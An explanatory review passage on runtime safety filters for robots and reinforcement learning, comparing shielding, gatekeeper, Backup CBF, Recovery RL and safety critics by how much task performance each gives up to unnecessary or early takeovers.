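### A safe filter that earns nothing

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) gives an extreme example with three states, which can be called home, away and crash. The backup keeps the system at home if it is already there, but leads to a crash from away. The task policy alternates between home and away and never crashes. It earns a reward of 1 per step, while the backup earns nothing.

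The backup's recoverable set contains only home. A filter that guards this set rejects the task policy's move to away on every step, so the system stays at home and the return is 0. Without the filter, the task policy would earn

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 100 when γ is 0.99, and it would be just as safe. Every takeover in the example is therefore unnecessary.

A delivery robot has the same problem at a tram crossing if its backup can only brake. It can safely stop on the pavement or drive straight across when no tram is coming, but it can't safely stop on the tracks. A filter that requires safe braking at every moment will never let it cross.

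Checking only the task policy leads to the opposite mistake. In a second example by Miller and colleagues, every action taken in the state "away" leads to a crash. A filter that looks one step ahead lets the system enter that state because it hasn't crashed yet, and no controller can then prevent the crash. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because an unavoidable crash can always be more steps ahead than the filter checks. The paper describes this kind of lookahead as popular, even though researchers already knew it doesn't guarantee safety.

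### Searching for a later switch

Kim and colleagues call the cause of these unnecessary takeovers "safety evaluation on backup". Shielding and Backup CBF test whether the backup would be safe if it took over now or one control cycle from now. If it would not be, they intervene, even when continuing with the task policy would have been safe.

The gatekeeper filter, from the same research group, also tests later switching times. For each switching time *T*_S, it simulates the task policy for *T*_S seconds and then the backup for *T*_B seconds. It certifies *T*_S if the whole simulated path is safe and ends in the terminal set. The filter searches for the latest certified switching time up to a horizon *T*_H. If it finds one greater than zero, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

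| Filter | Condition for leaving the task policy alone | Action if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | The proposed action does not reduce the backup's safety margin too quickly | The closest action that meets the condition |
| Model predictive shielding | The backup works after one more cycle of the task policy | The backup's action |
| gatekeeper | The backup works after some stretch of the task policy, up to *T*_H | The backup's action |

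*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that a certified path is safe for all future time, even though the filter simulates the path only until it reaches the terminal set.

In the three-state example, the task policy takes the system from home to away and back in two steps, and the backup works at home. A gatekeeper filter that looks at least two steps ahead therefore leaves the task policy in control and earns the full return. Shielding looks only one step ahead, so it never lets the system leave home.

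Suppose the tracks at the tram crossing take up 4 metres of the delivery robot's path and no tram is due for ten seconds. The robot is 2.1 metres from the tracks, travelling at its full speed of 2 metres per second. If it drove on for one more cycle and then braked fully, it would stop 10 centimetres onto the tracks, so shielding brakes. If it drove on for 2.1 seconds before braking, it would stop just beyond them, so gatekeeper lets it cross. With a search horizon of only 2 seconds, gatekeeper would not find this option and would brake too.

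The extra freedom requires more trust in the prediction. If the robot braked just as it entered the tracks, it would stop on them, so its safety depends on the task policy behaving as simulated until the robot is about halfway across. Shielding relies on the prediction for only one cycle at a time. This difference matters if the task policy is a neural network reacting to noisy sensors, or if other traffic may change course.

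### Comparing the filters state by state

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which each filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged. Both their results assume that all filters share the same task policy, backup and model.

In every state where shielding leaves the task policy alone, gatekeeper does too, as long as its search horizon is at least one cycle. Shielding passes an action only if the backup works after one more cycle of the task policy. Gatekeeper also checks that switching time, so it passes the action too.

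The result for Backup CBF covers only the interior of its inactive set, relative to the recoverable set. At an interior point, Backup CBF also leaves the task policy alone in all nearby recoverable states. The proof goes as follows:

1. Starting from an interior point, the task policy runs uncorrected for some short time.
2. Backup CBF never lets the system leave the recoverable set, so the backup still works at the end of that time.
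3. Following the task policy for that time and then the backup is therefore a certified path, so gatekeeper leaves the task policy in control.

The argument fails at the edge of the inactive set, where Backup CBF may start correcting immediately. The short time in step 1 may also be less than one control cycle. Gatekeeper's computer implementation tries only whole cycles, so it could miss that path and take over where Backup CBF would not.

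One of the paper's simulations shows where the additional states come from. An object moves past a round obstacle. Its task policy follows a line on one side, and its backup steers towards a line on the other. Switching to the backup before the object has passed the obstacle may cause a collision, but continuing with the task policy and switching later is safe. In the plots, gatekeeper's inactive set is visibly larger than those of the other two filters.

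These comparisons don't establish how often each filter takes over during a whole run. An early takeover changes which states the system visits next, which may lead to more or fewer takeovers later.

### Results in the hallway and on the highway

In the hallway and highway tests described earlier, gatekeeper had the highest nominal share. It was also the only filter that let the robot reach the end of the hallway.

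| | Backup CBF | Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, nominal share | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway, reached goal | No | No | Yes |
| Highway, nominal share | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway, reached goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the hallway, the obstacle filled the corridor and moved at twice the robot's top speed. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the side pocket while the obstacle passed once. It left when the filter could certify a long enough run under the task policy, and it did not have to retreat again.

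On the highway, gatekeeper never intervened and the car finished, so the task policy would have been safe without a filter. The first intervention by each of the other filters was therefore unnecessary, and the later ones happened only because the first had moved the car off its course. In total, shielding overrode the task policy on 32.5% of steps, and Backup CBF did so on 39.2%. Unnecessary takeovers can't be counted this way in the hallway, because some takeovers there were needed, and even gatekeeper intervened on 12.5% of steps.

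The evidence is narrow. Kim and colleagues ran five trials of each scenario, varied only the robot's starting conditions, and reported averages without the spread. They also chose backups that make an early switch look dangerous. The highway backup moved the car across an occupied lane to a distant one, although the car's own lane was clear. A backup that braked in its own lane would probably have passed the shielding test from the start, so gatekeeper would have had little to improve.

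The hallway test also used an obstacle that was easy to predict because it repeated the same movement. Gatekeeper checked up to 10 seconds of motion under the task policy and another 12 under the backup, so it required the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. A pedestrian's position can't be predicted that far ahead. With a short horizon or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper can behave almost exactly like shielding.

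Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In the hallway, checking the switching times one after another took an average of 10.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.3 for shielding. Checking them in parallel cut this to 1.3 milliseconds without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues train a neural network to decide on each step which controller should act. The network earns a reward for each step under the task policy, which they call the untrusted controller, and a large penalty in unsafe states. For a deterministic system with *n* states and a maximum reward per step of *r*_max, they set the penalty to

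*r*_max / (γ^n (1 − γ)).

If a switching rule that depends only on the current state ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within *n* steps. The penalty for reaching one, even after discounting, is larger than all the reward the rule could collect, so every unsafe rule has a negative return. Safe rules have a nonnegative return, so the best rule must be safe if any safe rule exists.

This proof covers only the best possible rule, which the training algorithm, PPO, may not find. The researchers also replaced *n* with the maximum episode length, because their vehicle models have far too many states. They evaluated the network after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best-performing version among those that had been safe. The evidence for its safety is therefore empirical, namely that it had no failures in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. That result is still compatible with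 a failure rate of up to about 3% per run.

The network was compared with two lookahead methods. Simulation switching runs a few simulations of the task policy and hands control to the backup if they predict a violation. Reachability switching makes the same decision using a computed region that contains every state the system might reach. Except in the cruise-control scenario, both methods checked only whether the task policy would stay safe during the lookahead, so neither guaranteed safety.

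In all five scenarios, one or more vehicles follow a leader without getting too close. The table shows the share of time the task policy was in control. The first three columns of figures come from the starting conditions used to train the network, and the last two are averages over the 100 randomised runs.

| Scenario | Simulation | Reachability | Learned | Reachability, randomised | Learned, randomised |
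|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 69.8% | 12.1% | 54.3% | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Turning vehicle | 69.0% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Turning vehicle, obstacle | 51.6% | 77.9% | 52.8% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 66.2% | 64.6% | 89.0% | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers, obstacle | – | 53.8% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The learned switch used the task policy much more than reachability switching did in three scenarios, but less in the turning-vehicle scenario with an obstacle and the four-follower scenario. The paper's main explanation is that training produced a safe policy but not the best one. It also suggests that the safety requirement left little to optimise in these two scenarios. This second explanation is hard to accept for the turning vehicle, because reachability switching used the task policy 78% of the time there without a failure. Many of the learned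 switch's takeovers in that scenario were probably unnecessary.

With the turning vehicle, simulation switching used the task policy even more than the learned switch did, and it stayed safe in all three sets of starting conditions. But in cruise control, it broke the safety rule in two of three sets. Reachability switching broke it in one, even though the researchers had worked out the recoverable set exactly for the cruise-control tests. With four followers, reachability switching took 876 milliseconds per decision, compared with 6 for the learned switch.

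Using the task policy more often does not always improve task performance. A second version of the network was trained with a reward for keeping the follower near its assigned position. In cruise control, use of the task policy fell from 65.3% to 5.6%, and the average distance to the leader fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.6. The task policy alternated between full acceleration and full braking, whereas the backup adjusted its speed gradually. Most takeovers in the second version probably helped the task, whether or not safety required them.

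### Why chattering happens and what it costs

When a system chatters, each takeover may be necessary at that moment, but a different filter could have avoided most of them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) associates chattering with filters that switch only at the edge of the safe set, which are in principle the least restrictive.

An ideal switching filter need not chatter. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains that, with exact arithmetic and either no disturbance or the worst possible one, the safety controller can hold the system exactly on the switching boundary. Chattering can start when a disturbance pushes the system alternately inwards and outwards, and control may then switch as fast as the disturbance changes direction. The paper makes switches less frequent by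 changing gradually from one control law to the other near the boundary.

Correcting filters can chatter too. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) studies a filter that plans a safe path on every cycle and makes the smallest possible correction to the next command. Because the filter ignores later corrections, it repeatedly lets a drone fly very close to the limit and then has to push it back hard.

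Besides reducing performance, chattering can lead to the safety violations that the filter is supposed to prevent. The filter's guarantee assumes a known limit on the model's error, and engineers may not have measured that error for such rapid changes in command.

The researchers' solution is to minimise the corrections over the next *M* steps together:

*w*_0‖*u*_task,0 − *u*_0‖² + … + *w*_{M−1}‖*u*_task,M−1 − *u*_{M−1}‖²,

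where *u*_task,j is the task policy's predicted command *j* steps ahead, *u*_j is the filter's planned command, and *w*_j is a weight. The filter predicts the task policy's commands by simulating it. The safety constraints stay the same, so the original guarantee still holds under the same assumptions.

On a Crazyflie drone, increasing *M* from 1 to 10 reduced the average swing near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. But the filter also starts correcting earlier, sometimes when the next command alone would have been safe. Penalising rapid changes in the commands would also smooth the flight, but it would alter harmless commands far from any limit.

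### Replacing an action before the failsafe triggers

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) proposes avoiding failsafe stops, in which the backup halts the robot, by replacing risky actions before they begin. Each action the agent chooses lasts several control cycles, and a shield checks on every cycle that the robot can still stop safely. An action may therefore pass the first check but trigger a stop partway through.

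The additional filter simulates the entire action followed by a stop. If the robot could collide with an obstacle at any position the obstacle might reach, the filter chooses another action in one of two ways. Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection looks for a safe target close to the original action's target. If either method finds nothing, the robot executes a neutral action, and the shield remains active.

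In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the trained agent triggered a failsafe on 2.5% of its steps. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly.

The 0.25% excludes the replaced actions, so it is not the share of steps on which the agent lost control. Some replacements may also be unnecessary. The check accounts for every movement the person might make, so an action that fails it might never have triggered a stop. Gatekeeper simulates further ahead to accept more actions, whereas this method does so to reject more. Rejecting more actions can still help the task if a small detour replaces a full stop.

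Random replacement was less effective on four navigation tasks from Safety Gym because it often found no action that passed. Projection greatly reduced failsafe stops on all four, with a slightly lower return than the shield alone. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a failsafe controller may be the only practical replacement when a system has too little time to work out which actions are safe.

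Thumm and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for failsafe stops. On one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often stops occurred. At 0.1, the agent avoided stops above all else and its performance collapsed. A learning method that adjusts the penalty automatically earned less reward than projection on the navigation tasks and could not learn the robot-arm task well even after extensive tuning.

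### Blending the two controllers

A filter can also shift control to the backup gradually. AutoSafe, described by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, executes a weighted average of the two actions:

*u* = (1 − λ) *u*_task + λ *u*_backup.

The weight λ depends on a safety margin *m*, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge:

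λ = (e^{*p*(1 − *m*)} − 1) / (e^{*p*} − 1).

At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The parameter *p* determines how late the backup's influence grows. The system learns *p* along with the task policy, within a permitted range of 1 to 25. Halfway to the edge, the backup has a weight of 38% if *p* is 1 and almost none if *p* is 25.

Cao and colleagues compared this with a Simplex filter that switches abruptly between the same kinds of controller. Both systems trained their task policies with the filter active. The table gives averages over five training runs.

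| Task | Return, abrupt | Return, blended | Violations, abrupt | Violations, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The quadrotor result is by far the clearest. The difference for the four-legged robot is much smaller than the variation between runs, and abrupt switching did slightly better on glucose control.

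Most of the gain probably comes from better learning. In another cart-pole test, the backup steered the cart towards the centre while the task policy tried to reach a target up to 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching and a target 10 or 20 centimetres away, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, as errors in the learned values rose sharply. With blending, the backup's weight kept falling. These comparisons can't show how much blending would help a policy that had finished training.

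Nominal share is also a poor measure of a blended system. Under the formula, the backup has some influence whenever the margin is below 1, so the system almost never executes the task policy's exact action. A strict count would put the nominal share near zero, even if the backup's average weight were only 1%.

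## How return changes with the takeover threshold

Many robots have no model accurate enough to simulate a backup controller, so their filters estimate the risk of each proposed action and take over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold should prevent some accidents, but it also triggers more takeovers in states that were safe. Researchers have to measure both return and violations at several thresholds to find out how much return the robot loses each time the threshold is lowered.

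### From estimated risk to takeover

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

Q_risk(*s*, *a*) = E[ *c*_0 + γ_risk *c*_1 + γ_risk² *c*_2 + … ],

where *c*_t is 1 if the system breaks a safety rule at step *t* and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at its first violation, so if γ_risk were 1, this would be the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup takes over when Q_risk(*s*, *a*) is greater than a threshold ε_risk.

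In practice γ_risk is below 1, so the threshold is not a simple probability. A violation certain to happen in *k* steps has a risk of γ_risk^k. If γ_risk is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the filter reacts to a certain collision only when it is five steps away. At full speed, the delivery robot would then be 1 metre from the bollard, half its stopping distance. With γ_risk at 0.95, the same threshold can trigger a takeover 23 steps ahead. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ_risk is too high, the estimated risk spreads across so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

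The risk estimate assumes that the backup, called the recovery policy, will keep taking over when needed. A better recovery policy therefore lowers the estimate, so the same threshold triggers fewer takeovers.

### The price of false alarms

Suppose a critic raises a false alarm on 2% of its checks, independently each time, and each alarm gives the backup control for 10 steps. The task policy acts for an average of 49 steps between alarms, so the backup is in control for 10 of every 59 steps, or about 17% of the time. If a lower threshold doubles the false-alarm rate to 4%, the task policy gets only 24 steps between alarms and the backup's share rises to about 29%. For a false-alarm rate *p* and recoveries of *L* steps, the share is

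*pL* / (1 − *p* + *pL*).

If the task policy earns 1 per step and the backup earns 0.5, the average reward falls from about 0.92 to 0.85. If recoveries lasted 5 steps instead of 10, the backup's share of steps would return to 17%, even at the higher false-alarm rate.

The value of the lower threshold depends on how many real dangers it catches. Suppose the critic's scores for safe and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 4 standard deviations apart, and that an improved critic increases this distance to 5.

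| False-alarm rate | Time under backup | Dangers missed, original critic | Dangers missed, improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 17% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 29% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 8% | 47% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Lowering the threshold moves the system down the table and along a cost-return curve, so it misses fewer dangers but spends more time under the backup. A better critic shifts the whole curve. The improved critic misses fewer dangers with the backup in control 9% of the time than the original does with it in control 47% of the time. A better recovery policy also shifts the curve, because it rescues the system more often, hands back control sooner or loses less reward in the meantime. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly proves that, in the oversight of AI systems, the penalty on risk can shrink as the risk signal gets better at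 separating harmful actions from a safe default.

Real false alarms are rarely independent. A critic that wrongly rates one doorway as unsafe may raise an alarm every time the robot approaches it and prevent every delivery, even if its overall false-alarm rate is low. Retraining the task policy at each threshold may also flatten the curve, especially with a penalty on interventions, because the policy can learn to avoid states that cause alarms.

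### Why one point is not enough

Suppose filter A earns a return of 90 with violations in 2% of episodes, and filter B earns 80 with violations in 1%. These results don't show which filter is better, because A may simply have a looser threshold. If A's threshold were tightened until it also had violations in 1% of episodes, its return might fall to 85, which is still higher than B's, or to 70, which is lower.

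If A had both a higher return and fewer violations, it would be better at those settings, but a designer still wouldn't know how much return would be lost by making it more cautious. Tuning can also hide a steep curve, because researchers report the best setting they found and not how quickly performance falls on either side of it. Comparing returns at the same level of safety, as Zhang and colleagues did for their humanoid robot, makes the ranking fairer, but measuring the slope still requires testing each method at several thresholds.

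### Recovery RL and its threshold sweep

Recovery RL trains a task policy on reward alone and a recovery policy to minimise the risk estimated by a critic. Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations, which the researchers produced by methods such as steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. Both keep learning during the task. One version of the recovery policy maps each state directly to an action, and another plans ahead with a learned model of the system.

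The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method on each task. Three were simple navigation tasks, and a fourth was a maze that the agent saw only through images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, and in one of these another arm moved through the workspace. The comparison methods were an unconstrained learner and five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety.

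The main measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. However, this ratio can reward a method for doing very little. An agent with 100 successes and 4 violations scores 20.2, while one with 30 successes and no violations scores 31. The separate counts are more informative. On the block task without the moving arm, Recovery RL with planned recoveries had more successes and fewer violations than any of the alternatives. With the moving arm, at least one alternative succeeded more often.

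On the simpler block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried several thresholds and values of γ_risk. For a given γ_risk, violations stayed fairly low and successes did not fall much across the range of thresholds. The competing methods were more sensitive to the size of their safety penalties. Added caution therefore seems to have reduced performance only slightly on this task, but the paper plots the results without giving values, so it doesn't report how much performance fell with each increase in caution.

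The curve may have been flatter partly because a violation ends the episode, so a takeover that prevents one also lets an attempt continue that might still succeed. The threshold may also have had little effect on when takeovers happened. With γ_risk at 0.85, the tuned value for planned recoveries on this task, lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 makes the filter react eight steps before a violation that is certain to happen, instead of six.

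The sweep covers only one of the six simulated tasks. For the others, the paper reports results at one tuned threshold per method. These thresholds range from 0.05 to 0.35 and are hard to compare because γ_risk also changes. A threshold of 0.05 with γ_risk at 0.55 triggers a takeover five steps before a violation that is sure to happen, almost as early as a threshold of 0.35 with γ_risk at 0.85.

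Performance on the simpler block task fell sharply without the initial training on recorded violations, but much less without updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task. Training on 1,000 recorded steps was enough for good performance, compared with the 20,000 used in the main tests.

Recovery RL also depended on recording the task policy's proposed action, even when the recovery policy acted. It rarely succeeded when it recorded the executed action instead. The task policy learned with SAC, which had worked well with corrected actions on Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum, so the pendulum result evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

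Planned recoveries did much better than direct ones on both block tasks. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, so the difference probably comes from a better recovery policy, which shifts the curve of return against threshold, and not just from a better threshold. They suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

On the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations. A lower threshold could have prevented those violations only by starting the recovery earlier.

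The physical trial used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. Guided by images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained violations. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. Recovery RL also did better in a second trial, where the robot had to avoid an invisible forbidden zone.

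With only three runs per method and two competitors, the size of that advantage is uncertain. In the obstacle trial, the recovery policy was not in control during any of Recovery RL's violations, so the critic had failed to trigger a takeover. A lower threshold might have triggered one in some of these cases, but the robot used only a threshold of 0.05, so the trial provides no measure of how many false alarms a lower one would have added.

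### A permitted risk for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli's filter sets its threshold as a permitted risk per step. It learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The filter simulates the backup and surrounds each predicted state with a margin of *z* standard deviations. The task policy keeps control if every one of these regions is safe and the last lies inside the backup's invariant set. For a permitted risk ε, the margin satisfies

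Φ(*z*) = 1 − ε,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Permitted risk per step | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 |
| 0.00001 | 4.26 |

Making the limit a thousand times stricter, from 0.01 to 0.00001, widens the margin by 83%. Halving the model's uncertainty would more than offset this increase. At these low levels of risk, collecting better data can therefore raise return more than relaxing the threshold would.

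This calculation assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests on the obstacle tasks, the predicted states were slightly but detectably skewed from the twelfth simulated step onwards. Errors with heavier tails than a bell curve would make the true risk higher than the permitted risk.

A stricter limit adds no computation with this method. A filter that used random simulation would need about 46,000 runs without a failure before each decision to show, with 99% confidence, that the risk is below 0.0001, and ten times as many for 0.00001.

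The paper gives the permitted risk in its main results as 0.00001 per step. But the safety guarantees it lists, such as 98% over 200 steps, correspond to 0.0001, which is also the default in its table of settings. Either way, it reports results for only one risk limit per task.

The table compares the filter with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts its safety penalty during training. The figures are averages over five training runs. At the end of training, the filter was safe in every test on all ten tasks, although violations occurred earlier, before its model was accurate.

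| Task | Return, filter | Return, CPO | Safe, CPO | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Safe, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 100% | 188.0 | 91.0% |
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 152.0 | 98.0% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 91.3 | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.2 | 32.5 | 100% | 32.9 | 100% |
| Obstacle on the route | 22.9 | 15.3 | 93.9% | 34.2 | 0% |
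| Obstacle and boundary | 4.7 | 8.6 | 90.0% | 33.4 | 14.8% |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | 8.6 | 92.4% | 33.4 | 0% |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.9 | 97.4% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 96.9% | 24.1 | 7.3% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% | 624 | 0% |

On the road tasks, where the safety rule is a speed limit, the filtered policy earned almost the same return as policies that broke the limit. On the moving cart-pole, it earned only a fifth of CPO's return, and CPO was safe 98% of the time. A designer who could tolerate a few failures might prefer CPO for that task.

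The backup, which brings the cart-pole back to one balanced position, is more likely than the risk limit to be the main reason for the low return on that task. Ordinary shielding also earned little there, even though it had an exact model and needed no margin for uncertainty. If so, raising the permitted risk would recover little of the lost return.

### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

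Designers can also build caution into the critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure. Adding the same amount to every estimate would have the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the system would only move along its curve. In practice the overestimates are uneven, which can make it harder for the critic to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

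*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) tries to shift the curve with a critic that is cautious mainly where it is uncertain. The method, called the Uncertain Safety Critic, measures uncertainty by how much a recorded example would change the critic's parameters. Training pushes the critic harder to overestimate cost as this uncertainty grows, and doubles that pressure where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain actions, the method also moves the cost estimates towards those for similar actions with low uncertainty.

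The critic shapes a single policy by penalizing predicted safety costs and does not trigger takeovers, so the experiments test the quality of the risk estimates but not their use in a backup system. The table shows reward, then cost (a count of violations), for six simulated tasks.

| Task | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
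| Car to goal, easier | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car pressing buttons, easier | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car pressing buttons, harder | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
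| Running robot with speed limit | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a higher reward and a lower cost than the conservative critic on the harder goal task, the harder button task and the robot arm. Both reward and cost were higher on the easier button task, and both were lower on the running robot. On these two tasks, the critics could be at different points on the same trade-off curve between reward and cost. Every difference between the two critics is smaller than the spread the paper reports for the conservative critic.

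Bethell and colleagues highlight a cost reduction of nearly 40% on the easier button task, measured against the agent with no safety critic. The conservative critic reduced cost slightly more, by 41%, but with less reward.

The evidence that the estimates themselves improved is stronger. On the harder goal task, the researchers compared each critic's predictions with the true costs. The error in how predicted cost changed from place to place was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 1.95 for the conservative one. A policy uses these changes to learn which way to move to reduce cost. However, the conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones better overall, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.08. The paper uses one setting per task, so it can't show whether the better estimates shift the curve at other levels of caution.

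### Caution that shrinks as the model improves

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to the uncertainty of a learned model. Its system, Dyna-SAuR, trains several models of the robot and treats disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. It has no separate backup policy. Instead, a learned filter corrects actions that would lead to a failure or into a region where the uncertainty is above a limit. As the robot collects data, the models agree over a larger region, so the filter allows more actions at the same risk tolerance.

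In one test, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without tipping the pole too far. In the other, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height and the lean of its torso within limits. The researchers compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, with an earlier learned filter called DH-RL, and with Infoprop-Dyna, a similar model-based learner that ignores safety. They ran each method ten times.

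Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the other methods, and it failed at most once per run on the cart-pole. Its return was the highest of the three safe methods on the cart-pole and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walking robot. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return on both tasks. On the walking robot, part of the gap comes from the safety rule rather than the filter, because the height limit rules out some jumps that would earn more reward. The paper plots the returns but doesn't list their values.

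This safety record required a lot of initial data collected without safety constraints, with 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and four million for the walking robot. The failure counts exclude this stage. The walking robot's return also stopped improving during training, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the trusted region is hard to expand in systems with many dimensions.

One ablation shows that a more restrictive filter can lower return without improving safety. Training normally penalizes the filter slightly for ruling out a large share of the possible actions. Without this penalty, return fell on both the cart-pole and the walking robot. The cart-pole's filter still worked well, but the walking robot failed more often.

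Eisele and colleagues also varied how far ahead the filter looks on the cart-pole. They changed its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 and 0.995, which changes the average horizon from 100 steps to 50 and 200. Neither return nor failures changed significantly. However, this sweep varied the horizon rather than the limit on uncertainty, and the main results use only one setting of that limit per task.

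That limit may have been stricter than necessary. On the cart-pole, every tested action within the limit had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, but so did actions across a much larger region outside it. A looser limit might therefore raise return with little effect on safety. But it might also cause more failures, because small one-step errors can accumulate over the long simulated runs that the filter learns from.

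## Measured costs on physical machines and with human drivers

In the earlier examples, the delivery robot has an exact position estimate, and its brakes work as its model predicts. Physical robots have noisy sensors, delays and imperfect models, all of which can make a filter intervene earlier. When the task policy is a human driver, engineers also can't use some of the remedies described so far. They can't train the driver for thousands of simulated hours with the filter running, and a filter such as gatekeeper can't reliably simulate what the driver will do next.

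The most direct way to measure the performance lost to the filter is to run the same task on the same machine with and without it. Few hardware trials do this, and many only show that the filter worked.

### Why noise, delay and model error cause earlier takeovers

Suppose the delivery robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. To be sure of stopping, the filter must treat the bollard as 10 centimetres closer than measured. If the measurement is also 0.1 seconds old, the robot may have travelled another 20 centimetres since. If the brakes deliver only 0.9 metres per second squared instead of 1, the stopping distance from full speed grows by 22 centimetres. The filter has to intervene about half a metre earlier to allow for all three.

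Noise can also trigger takeovers directly. Suppose the robot's route stays 10 centimetres farther from a wall than the distance at which the filter takes over, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Each check then has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks per second would produce a false takeover about every four seconds. Moving the route another 10 centimetres from the wall would cut false takeovers to about one an hour, but the robot could no longer use that space.

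In simulations reported in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a safety filter intervened more often when there was a 20-millimetre error in the position of the battery terminals, and task success fell from 44.3% to 37.5%.

Delay matters even with perfect sensors, because a filter checks safety only at intervals. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) calculates how far the state can move between checks and shrinks the safe set to cover that movement. The bound has the same exponential form as van Wijk and colleagues' margin for disturbances, with the time between checks in place of the length of the simulated recovery. In a simulation by Brunke and colleagues, a filter that ran 10,000 times per second needed only a tiny margin. At 100 times per second,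 the theoretical margin left the filter with no permissible command. With no margin, the slower filter worked about as well as the faster one, so the theoretical margin was probably far too cautious.

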